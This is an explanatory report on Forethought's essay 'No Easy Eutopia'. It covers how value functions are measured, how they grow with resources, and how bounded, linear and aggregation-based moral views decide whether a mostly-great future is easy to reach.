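# Bounded, unbounded and linear value functions in Forethought's "No Easy Eutopia"

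## What is a mostly-great future, and how is its value measured?

*No Easy Eutopia* is an essay in moral philosophy about what share of humanity's possible futures would achieve most of the value within reach. Fin Moorhouse and the moral philosopher William MacAskill, both researchers at Forethought, published it in August 2025. A eutopia, from the Greek *eu-* ("good" or "well"), is a very good future that people might reach, unlike a utopia, whose Greek roots mean "no place".

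"No Easy Eutopia" is part of Forethought's series *Better Futures* (2025), which treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance that humanity survives the near term (Surviving) multiplied by how well things go if it does (Flourishing). Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of what is achievable. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise the product from 0.08 to 0.10, while raising Flourishing to 20% would double it. If Flourishing were already 90%, there would be little room to improve it, and preventing catastrophe would be the better priority. So it matters a good deal whether a surviving civilisation would get close to the best achievable future more or less automatically.

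The future could turn out mostly great in two ways, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to an expedition reaching an uninhabited island. The ship may arrive because the island is big and close, or because the crew navigates well. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island. A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), is about the navigation, meaning whether people in the future will work out what is best and steer towards it. A ship can still reach a small island if its crew navigates well. Similarly, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight.

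### A scale built from gambles

To claim that a future achieves "most" of the possible value, one needs numbers for value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill get them from gambles. They begin with a moral view that ranks *prospects*, a prospect being a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The ranking has to satisfy four conditions, the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

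- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Swapping one part of a gamble for something better, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the gamble worse.

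Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any such ranking there is a function *v* such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value, the probability-weighted average of *v*, is higher. Decision theorists usually take *v* to measure a person's preferences. The philosopher John Broome takes it to measure objective betterness, an alternative that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes. The essay uses *v* in this second sense. The ranking does not determine the zero point or the size of the unit, which can differ between equally valid scales, as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

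Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0, meaning that the human population falls to nothing and no morally valuable successor takes its place. They have near-term extinction in mind, because a species that dies out after a million happy years has already produced plenty of value. They give the value 1 to a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The percentile comes from a probability distribution based on much better information than anyone has today, but not on knowledge of how chaotic processes will turn out. They don't define the benchmark by the reader's beliefs at the time of reading, because the reader could then never change their mind about how good a best feasible future is. They also want the benchmark to stay the same even if an action improves every possible outcome. Each moral view has its own best feasible future, since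 the views disagree about what is good.

With both ends fixed, the value of any future F in between follows from one comparison. Write B for the best feasible future and E for extinction, and look for the probability *p* at which F is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of B and chance 1 − *p* of E. Then

*v*(F) = *p*.

Continuity guarantees that such a *p* exists. The scale also extends below 0 and above 1. If a gamble with chance *q* of B and chance 1 − *q* of some terrible future is exactly as good as extinction, that future's value is −*q*/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.5 its value is −1, which makes it as bad as B is good. Futures above the 99.99th percentile can be worth more than 1.

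A *mostly-great future* is one worth more than 0.5 on this scale, and a *eutopia*, or near-best future, is one worth more than 0.9. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 adds as much value as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Common-sense utopia

The essay's main test case is a future called *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose from many different groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, the natural world has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or non-biological beings.

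To measure the value of common-sense utopia, we can compare a guarantee of it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Its value is the chance of the best feasible future at which the two options are equally good. Someone who finds them equally good at an 80% chance values common-sense utopia at 0.8, which makes it mostly great but short of a eutopia. That person would prefer the guarantee to a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future, which is worth only 0.6. Someone who finds them equally good at 30% values common-sense utopia at 0.3 and must prefer the same gamble to the guarantee, despite its 40% chance of extinction.

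That second ranking makes a value below 0.5 very hard to believe, because it implies that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than the certainty of a free, peaceful and very happy world. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi report their own common-sense intuition that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be preferable to common-sense utopia. Turning down that more extreme gamble commits a person only to a value above 0.001. To count common-sense utopia as mostly great, they must also turn down the coin flip, as most people probably would.

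Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the claim is counterintuitive but come to think the intuition is wrong. Part of their case is that a world can look like a common-sense utopia and still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. Perhaps humans own digital minds that enjoy their work, but owning a being with moral status is wrong. Perhaps people have engineered themselves for bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too, or have sacrificed bliss for knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. If value is a product of many such factors, one bad factor can make the total very low. They also suspect that the intuition reflects a psychological illusion like the hedonic treadmill. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and find that their lives could still be much better. A society that reached its imagined ideal might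 reset its expectations in the same way.

The scale ranks prospects by how good they are, which is a guide to what to hope for. It doesn't imply that anyone *should* take the coin flip, because a moral view can add rules about what people may do. Someone might think the gamble better and also think it very wrong to impose a large risk of death on everybody else. The framework is therefore compatible with many non-consequentialist views, on which the right act is not always the one with the best results.

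This way of measuring value excludes some views. On certain views, neither of two outcomes is better, yet they are not equally good, for instance a small society of deep contemplation and a huge one full of ordinary pleasures. These views violate completeness, which Moorhouse and MacAskill admit is a very substantive assumption. If common-sense utopia were incomparable with every gamble offering between a 20% and a 90% chance of the best feasible future, it would have no single value on the scale, and there would be no answer to whether it passes 0.5. The essay also sets aside views that reject the idea of one future being impartially better than another. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not call such views unreasonable, so their conclusion about "most plausible views" covers only views on which futures can be given numerical values.

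### Fussy and easygoing views

How much value a moral view assigns to common-sense utopia is one sign of how demanding the view is. As a general measure, Moorhouse and MacAskill use the probability of a future that the view counts as mostly great, given that humanity survives and that no one tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes because they are best. If this probability is very low, the view is *fussy*; they suggest less than 1% as an illustrative threshold. The higher the probability, the more *easygoing* the view.

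The second condition separates how common mostly-great futures are without deliberate effort from how good people are at bringing them about. The benchmark, the best feasible future, is drawn from the distribution over all futures, including those in which people work hard and successfully at making the world as good as possible. But mostly-great futures are counted only among those in which nobody makes that extra effort. A view can therefore count as fussy partly because deliberate effort could achieve so much, and not only because the view is hard to please. This fits the essay's purpose, which is to find out what a civilisation loses by not aiming for the best outcomes.

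Fussiness depends on facts about the world as well as on the moral view. A person who cares only about the number of flourishing human beings has a fussy view if civilisations tend to stay small, and a much less fussy one if they tend to expand and fill up with people. But if every future that is near-best on view B is also near-best on view A, and some further futures are near-best only on A, then A is strictly more easygoing than B, however likely those futures are.

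### Sorting views by how value grows

"No Easy Eutopia" groups moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls (matter, energy, space and time), so that it can check whole families of views at once. It first divides them into *bounded* views, on which no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value, and *unbounded* views, which have no such limit. It then divides bounded views by what the limit applies to, how high it is, and how the views combine good things with bad.

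| Class of view | How value behaves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, superlinear | Doubling resources more than doubles the best achievable value | Dropped |
| Unbounded, linear | Doubling resources doubles it | Fussy |
| Unbounded, sublinear | Doubling resources less than doubles it, but it never stops growing | Dropped |
| Bounded, whole universe | The limit applies to the total value of everything that exists | Linear in practice, so fussy |
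| Bounded, humanity's difference, high limit | The limit applies to what humanity adds, and lies far out of reach | Linear in practice, so fussy |
| Bounded, humanity's difference, low limit, separate aggregation | Goods and bads each pass through their own limiting function, and the results are added | Fussy about bads |
| Bounded, humanity's difference, low limit, joint aggregation | Bads are subtracted from goods, and the net total passes through the limiting function | Easygoing, but implausible |

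The growth rates describe the *most* value a given stock of resources could yield. A civilisation could still fall short of that maximum by using its resources poorly. The rates are also approximate. The standard example of a linear view is total utilitarianism, which holds that value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Even on this view, gains from specialisation or trade might make returns uneven at small scales. At very large scales the universe is much the same everywhere, so returns should even out.

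Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside two of the unbounded classes in a footnote. They object that superlinear views violate *separability*, the principle that each region of the universe contributes to the total independently of what happens in the others. They also call such views "ultra-fanatical" because they would justify a high risk of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly faster. The strength of this second objection depends on how steeply value rises with resources. If value grows with the square of resources, a 1% gain in resources justifies an extinction risk of about 2%, compared with 1% on a linear view. If value grows with the hundredth power, the same gain justifies a risk of about 63%. They say they hope for deeper work on this class. Leaving it out doesn't weaken their conclusion, however, because superlinear views are fussier than linear ones. On the squared view,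 a civilisation needs 71% of all resources, perfectly used, to reach half of the achievable value, compared with 50% on a linear view.

Views that are sublinear but unbounded face objections that apply to bounded views and objections that apply to linear ones. They violate separability, as bounded views do. Like linear views, they put no ceiling on value, so they are open to the charge of *fanaticism*, which is the willingness to give up a guarantee of something extremely good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. "No Easy Eutopia" adds that they are fussier than bounded views, though this does not by itself show that they are fussy.

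On one possible view, the value humanity adds grows with the logarithm of one plus the number of stars it puts to ideal use, out of the roughly 10²² that the essay counts as reachable. A perfect society around a single star achieves about 1.4% of the possible value, so common-sense utopia falls far short. But half the possible value takes only 10¹¹ stars, which is less than one average galaxy on the essay's figures. The view is also only mildly fanatical in practice, since no gamble with less than a 1.4% chance of the best feasible future would beat a guaranteed perfect society around one star. Such a view might well be easygoing if civilisations that survive usually spread across a galaxy and use it well. One would still have to specify how bads count against goods, and whether the logarithm applies to humanity's contribution or to the whole universe. The essay's verdict on bounded views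 depends on the same two choices.

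## When does value grow in proportion to resources, and why does that narrow the target?

Value grows in proportion to resources on separable views, on which each region of the universe contributes value independently of the others. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define separability for populations. A view is separable if adding the same further people to two populations never changes which, if either, is better. Total utilitarianism is separable because the added people contribute the same wellbeing to both totals. Average utilitarianism is not, because a new person with a wellbeing of 5 raises the average of a population at 3 and lowers that of a population at 7.

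Forethought's essay applies the idea to parcels of resources. Large regions of the universe are similar, so a second region can hold whatever made the first one valuable. If the second adds the same value regardless of the first, two regions are worth twice as much as one. On a nonlinear view, the thousandth region would add more or less than the first, and its contribution would depend on the other 999.

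### Scale and efficiency

About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, unless someone else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use anyway. A mostly-great future needs more than 10 billion galaxies, even if people use every one of them perfectly.

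People also have to use the resources well. Unless there is an exact tie, only one arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources. Since each parcel of resources counts separately, the best outcome repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest it might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

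The two requirements multiply:

value = share of resources used × average efficiency, relative to the best use.

A civilisation that uses 80% of the resources at 60% efficiency scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and just misses being mostly great. With the same share of resources, it would need an average efficiency above 62.5%.

This product compares a future with perfect use of all resources, but a best feasible future may fall short of that. If the future at the 99.99th percentile used 90% of resources at 90% efficiency, it would score 0.81. The civilisation in the example would then achieve 0.48/0.81, or 59%, of the best feasible value and would count as mostly great. So the strict version of the test assumes at least a one-in-10,000 chance that people will use nearly all resources with nearly perfect efficiency.

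### Is efficiency fat-tailed?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that efficiency, or value per unit of resources, is probably *fat-tailed* across the likely uses: a few uses are far better than the rest. Calculations not in the essay show how much this matters. Suppose a civilisation puts all its resources to a single use, without trying to find the best one. If efficiencies are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, it has a 50% chance of achieving more than half the maximum value, and the view isn't fussy at all. If efficiency is instead lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), and the best use sits at the 99.99th percentile and is 41 times as efficient as the median use, the chance falls to about 0.12%. Under the same lognormal assumptions, the chance drops below the essay's illustrative 1% threshold once the best use is about 6.4 times as efficient as the median.

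The essay first supports a fat tail by analogy with wealth, city size, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations, which are all fat-tailed. These analogies are weak. Money earns more money, and researchers find the papers that others already cite, but nothing similar obviously makes one use of matter more valuable than another. The cost-effectiveness of global health programmes is a closer comparison, since it measures good done per dollar. The essay also points out that efficiency will be fat-tailed if it is the product of performance along many dimensions, which is the strongest reason to expect a fat tail.

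Moorhouse and MacAskill add that most possible uses of resources have essentially no value. That is true, but nobody would ever choose most of those uses, and a value function's fussiness depends on the likely ones.

Their remaining evidence concerns experiences. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) report a 2019 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses as likely bots or non-serious answers. Respondents described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. In simulations, lognormally distributed experiences matched the answers for pleasure better than normally distributed ones did.

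The survey gives the essay only slight support. When comparing two pleasures, 88% of respondents stated a ratio larger than the one implied by their own ratings. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences together at the top of a 0–10 scale, but people may instead exaggerate when asked for a multiple. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge the risks of hyperbole and faulty memory, and call their support for the hypothesis tentative. The survey also measured intensity, whereas the essay's argument depends on value per unit of resources. An experience twice as intense might take twice the energy to produce.

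"No Easy Eutopia" argues that even someone unsure whether the tail is fat should have an *expected* distribution that is fat-tailed. Suppose the chance that a use of resources is at least ten times as good as the typical one is one in a billion if the tail is thin and one in a hundred if it is fat. Even with only 10% credence in the fat tail, the overall chance is about one in a thousand.

This doesn't establish that the target is probably narrow. Someone could have 90% credence that typical uses are 80% as efficient as the best, and 10% credence that they are 1% as efficient. On this view, a civilisation that puts everything to typical uses has a 90% chance of being mostly great. If typical uses are worth 1 in both cases, the best use is worth either 1.25 or 100. Its expected value is about 11, and the typical use achieves 9% of that. Uncertainty about the tail is therefore a good reason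 to think that much expected value lies in finding better uses, even though it gives little reason to be confident that most futures fall short.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also raise an objection to the scale requirement. A classical utilitarian might try to produce infinite value, trade with whoever may be simulating our world, or engage in *acausal trade*, in which civilisations that can't communicate each act on predictions of what the other would do in return. People would try the most promising avenues first, so further resources would bring diminishing returns. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual, and that more infinite value might still be better than less. Under the first reply, the target stays narrow but much of the scale requirement is lost, since a small share of resources might achieve most of the value.

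### The case for a limit

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia uses roughly one of the 10²² reachable stars, so it is worth at most about 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ as much, which makes it some 10¹⁷ times better. This fanaticism is the main reason "No Easy Eutopia" considers bounded views.

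*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives another reason to favour bounded values. The philosopher Vann McGee proved that a bookmaker can offer someone with unbounded values an endless series of bets that are each favourable on their own but together guarantee a loss. Nobody can take infinitely many bets, so the fanaticism objection has more practical force.

Another response to fanaticism is to change the decision rule instead of bounding value. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a rule based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Given enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, this rule still doesn't require anyone to accept a gamble whose advantage depends on a sufficiently tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Value can then stay linear, but the essay's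 scale requires ranking options by expected value, and a person who turns down such gambles no longer does that.

### Limiting the value of the whole universe

According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most natural bounded view limits the total value of everything that exists. They argue that this limit makes little difference in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the value function is almost linear.

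Take the curve f(x) = x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 without reaching it, and suppose humanity can add at most 100 units of good. In an otherwise empty universe, the first unit achieves about half of what is possible. If the rest of the universe already contains B units, adding x units raises the total value by

x / ((B + 1)(B + x + 1)).

When B is a million, the denominator hardly changes as x goes from 0 to 100, so the gain is almost exactly proportional to x.

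The curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) also rises towards 1, but with this curve a background of B shrinks every possible gain by the same factor. Adding x units raises the value by e^(−B) × (1 − e^(−x)), so the factor e^(−B) cancels when we compare one future with another. The table, calculated for this report, gives each contribution's gain as a share of the gain from 100 units.

| Humanity adds | x/(x + 1), background 0 | x/(x + 1), background one million | 1 − e^(−x), any background |
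|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50.5% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 10 units | 91.8% | 10.0% | over 99.9% |
| 50 units | 99.0% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |

So the essay's claim depends on the shape of the curve. A stretch of the curve counts as short only if the slope barely changes along it. On the exponential curve, the slope falls by 63% with every added unit, however large the background. A defender of the essay could ask why a limit on the whole universe's value should make the curve bend at a human scale. If the curve were 1 − e^(−x/1,000,000), value would again be nearly linear over humanity's 100 units. But one attraction of the exponential form is that a fixed background never affects which gambles are better, so nobody has to study distant galaxies to make a decision.

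Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for other views that are not separable. In one of their examples, an average utilitarian weighs the wellbeing of 10 billion living people against the risk of losing 10¹⁷ future people. With no background population, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a sacrifice of about 0.02 units of wellbeing per living person. With a background of 10²⁰ lives, the exchange rate is ten million times higher and almost matches that of a linear view. Their theorems don't cover capped totals. They also find an exception in geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which counts each person's wellbeing for a fixed fraction of the next-worse-off person's. A large background doesn't bring this view into line with any ordinary additive one. As with the exponential curve, the weights keep shrinking by the same proportion.

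Uncertainty about the background is also a problem, even for x/(x + 1). Humanity's 100 units add about 0.99 to the value of an empty universe, but only about 10⁻¹⁰ if the background is a million. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the universe is otherwise empty would therefore contribute about ten times as much to the expected gain as the crowded case, and value would be far from linear. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we can reach, but they are much less confident that it holds a background population larger than humanity's potential future. The essay's step from a bounded universe to linear value requires near-certainty that the background population is large, or a curve that flattens more slowly.

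### Limiting the difference humanity makes

Difference-making views avoid the question of distant civilisations by applying the limit to what humanity adds, but a very high limit still leaves them nearly linear. If the value of adding x units is x/(x + 1,000,000), and humanity can add at most 100, then 50 units achieve 50.0% of the value humanity could add, the same as with a background of a million. An easygoing view therefore needs a limit that humanity could come close to. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* says that a limit within practical reach looks like insensitivity to scale, while one far beyond it is indistinguishable from no limit.

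Such views have a problem with stochastic dominance, which Greaves et al. (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, illustrate with a coin toss. In a version of their example, the world will contain 10 units of good on heads and 0 on tails if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose A or B instead:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Total good if the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Total good under A | 20 | 10 |
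| Total good under B | 10 | 21 |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 21 |

For the world as a whole, B is better. Both options give a 50% chance of 10 units, but the other 50% brings 21 units under B and 20 under A. If we instead value the difference made, d, with the capped curve d/(d + 10), A is worth 0.5 for certain, while B has a 50% chance of 21/31, for an expected value of about 0.34. B would still be worth less than A if the 21 were raised to a billion, because the curve always stays below 1 and half of that is below 0.5.

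Greaves et al. conclude that a purely benevolent person, who cares only about how good the world is, can't have difference-making preferences. Someone might still have them for another reason, such as wanting their own actions to matter. That is little help here, because the essay's argument requires ranking futures by how good they are. The objection makes difference-making views less plausible, but whether they are fussy depends on how they weigh bad things against good ones.

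## Can a limit on value make a mostly-great future easy to reach?

Suppose a view sets the limit on the value humanity adds so low that common-sense utopia, around a single star, already gets halfway to it. Whether any larger and equally happy civilisation would then be mostly great depends on how the view counts the bad things that futures also contain, such as lives full of suffering.

### Capping goods and bads separately

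Let g be the total amount of good in a future and b the total amount of bad, in units such that one unit of good would exactly make up for one unit of bad on a linear view. Let v be a curve that passes through zero and flattens out as goods pile up. There are two ways to combine them:

- **Separate aggregation:** value = v(g) + v(−b)
- **Joint aggregation:** value = v(g − b)

Forethought's essay illustrates the difference with a choice between 10 goods with 1 bad and 5 goods with no bads. The essay doesn't specify a curve, but v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which levels off at 1 and −1, gives these values:

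| | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | v(9) = 0.90 | v(10) + v(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 |
| 5 goods, no bads | v(5) = 0.83 | v(5) = 0.83 |

The joint view prefers the first option and the separate view prefers the second. On the joint view, the one bad cancels the tenth good, which was adding less than 0.01 anyway. On the separate view, it is the first bad on its own curve, where the curve is steepest, and it costs 0.5. The same thing happens with any curve that is strictly concave for goods and treats bads as their mirror image. Whenever a future contains some bads but more goods, the joint view gives it the higher value. (The essay's main text prints the condition for this the wrong way round, but a footnote gives the general case correctly.)

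Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, and they show that it lets a tiny share of bads keep a future from being mostly great. In their example, the limit on goods is 1 and the limit on bads is −1, so that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.5. A civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads. Those bads add up to one star system's worth and, since the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, they count for −0.5 or worse. The goods can't contribute more than 1, so the total is below 0.5 and the future isn't mostly great. The same share of today's global wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

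Many people think that the worst possible world is much worse than the best one is good, or that there is no limit to how bad things can get. On these views, even less bad is enough. If every unit of bad counted as much as the first, half a star system's worth would be enough.

### How much depends on size

The fraction is tiny because the civilisation is enormous. On the separate view, the absolute amount of bad keeps a future from being mostly great, and a smaller civilisation can have a much larger share of bads before it reaches that amount. The calculation in the table below does not appear in the essay. It uses the same curve, counts common-sense utopia as one unit of good, and takes the limit of 1 as the value of the best feasible future.

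| Size, in common-sense utopias | Largest share of bads in a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 5 × 10¹¹ (one average galaxy) | 1 in 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10²² (every reachable star) | 1 in 10²² |

A civilisation ten times the size of common-sense utopia can be 6% bad and still score 0.90 − 0.375, or about 0.53. The essay's result therefore depends on vast expansion. If most surviving civilisations stay within a few dozen star systems and keep suffering rare, the separate view could well be easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how likely this scenario is.

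The result also depends on what counts as one bad. If the unit is a whole life, a happy life that includes some headaches and heartbreak counts as a good, and a huge civilisation might contain no bads. If the unit is a moment of experience, every headache counts as a bad, and common-sense utopia has plenty of them. Suppose its bads amount to 1% of its goods, and that we make exact copies of it. On the curve above, ten copies are worth 0.82, a hundred are worth 0.49, and ten thousand are worth 0.01, which is barely better than extinction. It is hard to believe that adding more happy societies of the same quality would ruin the future. This looks like a reason to doubt separate aggregation, at least with moments as the unit, as well as a reason to think eutopia is difficult.

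If the limit were higher, it would take more bads to spoil a future. Suppose the curve gets halfway to its limit at 10²⁰ common-sense utopias instead of one. A civilisation across all 10²² stars could then be just under 1% bad and still be mostly great. A civilisation with no bads would need about 1% of the reachable stars, compared with 50% on a linear view. But common-sense utopia would be worth only about 10⁻²⁰, so a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. The main reason for wanting a limit was to avoid that kind of trade.

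Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a higher limit makes a view fussy in the way linear views are. In the example, though, a mostly-great future requires much less expansion on this view than on a linear one, and it can contain far more suffering than on a view with a low limit. The view's main weakness is that it's hard to justify, since it fits neither the common intuition about common-sense utopia nor the simple idea that twice as much good is twice as valuable.

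### Subtracting bads first

Joint aggregation makes a mostly-great future much easier to reach. If a civilisation across all 10²² stars is 51% good and 49% bad, the surplus is 2%, or 2 × 10²⁰ stars' worth of good. If the limit is low, that is practically as good as a future can be. "No Easy Eutopia" accepts that such a view is probably easygoing, but argues that it is implausible for other reasons.

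One of them is *scale tipping*. A future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them has a net total of zero, so it is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future a eutopia, if such a utopia is a eutopia on its own, even though a million galaxies of suffering remain. Such an exact balance is very unlikely, so this is not much of a practical problem. But it shows that the joint view ignores how much suffering there is, which most people care about in addition to whether happiness outweighs it.

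Very bad futures are a problem for both methods. Suppose first that badness has a limit, and that a world already contains 1,000 units of bad and no good, which puts it at −0.999 on the curve used above. On the separate view, any amount of further suffering would lower the world's value by less than 0.001, and a thousandth of a common-sense utopia would make up for it. On the joint view, one should accept a coin flip between enough good to cancel the existing bads and an arbitrarily large increase in suffering, because its expected value is about −0.5, which is better than −0.999.

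Removing the limit on badness avoids these results, but the view then tends to favour extinction. If goods are capped at 1 and each unit of bad counts in full, a universe filled with bads is worth −10²². Extinction would then be better than near-certainty of the best feasible future if the chance of a universe filled with bads were more than one in 10²². Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the view need not favour extinction if humanity's absence would leave room for aliens who are more likely to create a terrible future.

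The essay raises the extinction worry against joint aggregation, but the worry applies equally to separate aggregation without a lower limit, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. The worry is therefore no reason to prefer the fussy separate view to the easygoing joint one. Scale tipping is a reason to prefer the separate view, but that view has its own strange implication about copies of a happy society.

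### Delaney's proposal

Oscar Delaney suggested a way to avoid scale tipping in August 2025, in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), by MacAskill and finm, the forum summary of the essay (finm is Moorhouse's username). On this proposal,

value = average wellbeing × f(number of individuals),

where f is a concave function that levels off as the population grows. When average wellbeing is negative, numbers count linearly, so more suffering never stops making things worse. One more happy star system among a million balanced galaxies hardly changes the average or the population, so it hardly changes the value. If f levels off only at a very high number, the view is close to total utilitarianism, because the average times the number of people is the total.

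MacAskill replied that this is the simplest sort of *variable-value view*, which Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed, with linearity added for negative worlds. He agreed that it avoids scale tipping, but said it has to apply to the difference humanity makes, because otherwise it is linear in practice. He also objected that it violates separability and probably makes near-term extinction look very good in expectation. Delaney accepted these as important weaknesses and said they were part of the reason for favouring total utilitarianism.

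MacAskill also wasn't sure that the proposal differed much from the joint views in the essay. An important difference is that a civilisation can make up for mediocre lives by having more of them on a joint view with a low limit, whereas on Delaney's view only the average matters once f has levelled off. Whether Delaney's view is fussy therefore depends on how good a life can get. Suppose everyone has a wellbeing of either +1 or −1, and +1 is the best achievable average. A large civilisation is then mostly great as long as fewer than a quarter of its people have bad lives, which makes the view fairly easygoing. But if the best feasible future has an average wellbeing of 100, perhaps because it contains minds very unlike ours, the same civilisation achieves at most 1% of the possible value.

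### Capping each kind of experience

MacAskill has since developed a bounded view with Christian Tarsney, co-author of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. His April 2026 draft, *The Saturation View*, starts by comparing two worlds of equal size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone lives an exact copy of the best life in Variety. Homogeneity has higher total and average wellbeing and is perfectly equal, so nearly all existing theories rank it first, but MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

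The Saturation View therefore puts a cap on each kind of experience. It arranges the possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. A good experience adds intensity to its own type, in proportion to its wellbeing, and to the types nearby. A concave function φ, which rises from 0 towards 1, converts intensity into value, so near-duplicates add less and less. Bad experiences have an intensity of their own. The value of a world w is

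V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at type s, C(s) is the most that type s can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region of the landscape. The formula applies separate aggregation to each type. MacAskill assumes that the contributions of all types add up to a finite amount, so total value has an upper and a lower limit.

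A toy version in the draft has nine cells in a square, with φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Each experience counts toward its own cell and the adjacent ones, at most six in total. Endless copies of one experience can therefore never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

The view applies to the whole world, so unlike difference-making views, it doesn't conflict with stochastic dominance. But a large population of aliens doesn't automatically make it linear in practice, because aliens affect the value of human lives only if their experiences resemble ours. If the two populations have entirely different kinds of experiences, their combined value is the sum of their separate values.

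In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill argues that eutopia is still a very narrow target. A future might contain only joyful and very diverse lives, yet achieve only a small share of the possible value because those lives are all human-inspired, if human-like experience is a small part of the range of possible experiences. Variety may also be what economists call a public good. If everyone looks for the best life for themselves, they may all choose much the same one, even though they would all prefer a more varied world.

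How narrow the target is depends on choices the view leaves open. In the toy version, copies of a single experience can approach 6/9 of the maximum, which is enough for a mostly-great future. The target becomes narrow if each experience lights up only a tiny part of the landscape. MacAskill prefers this version because, intuitively, a near-perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Someone who gave most of the weight to human-like experiences would get a much broader target. In the draft, the landscape is by default a mathematical structure chosen to produce an attractive theory, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises it for being calibrated to its authors' own moral intuitions. The claim that eutopia is a narrow target therefore rests partly on an intuition about how much unfamiliar kinds of experience matter.

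The Saturation View also doesn't support the intuition that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be. MacAskill wants the view to behave almost like total utilitarianism until the number of near-duplicates becomes enormous. If it does, a hundred billion people living around one star would be far below the limit.

### Objections to the Saturation View

MacAskill regards the *cheap suffering* problem as the strongest argument against the view. The view implies that if a kind of suffering is already common enough, more of it makes almost no difference. It also implies that in some situations it would be better to add any given amount of suffering, along with one barely happy life, than to do nothing. Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's announcement of *The Saturation View* (2026), points out that torture is no less bad for the victim because similar torture has already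 happened to others. Häberli adds that the value of people's actions would depend on the experiences of distant aliens, which nobody can find out about.

MacAskill replies that any view with a lower limit has similar results if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. An action would add one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the action has positive expected value. He would make the problem rarer by setting the limit on badness astronomically high.

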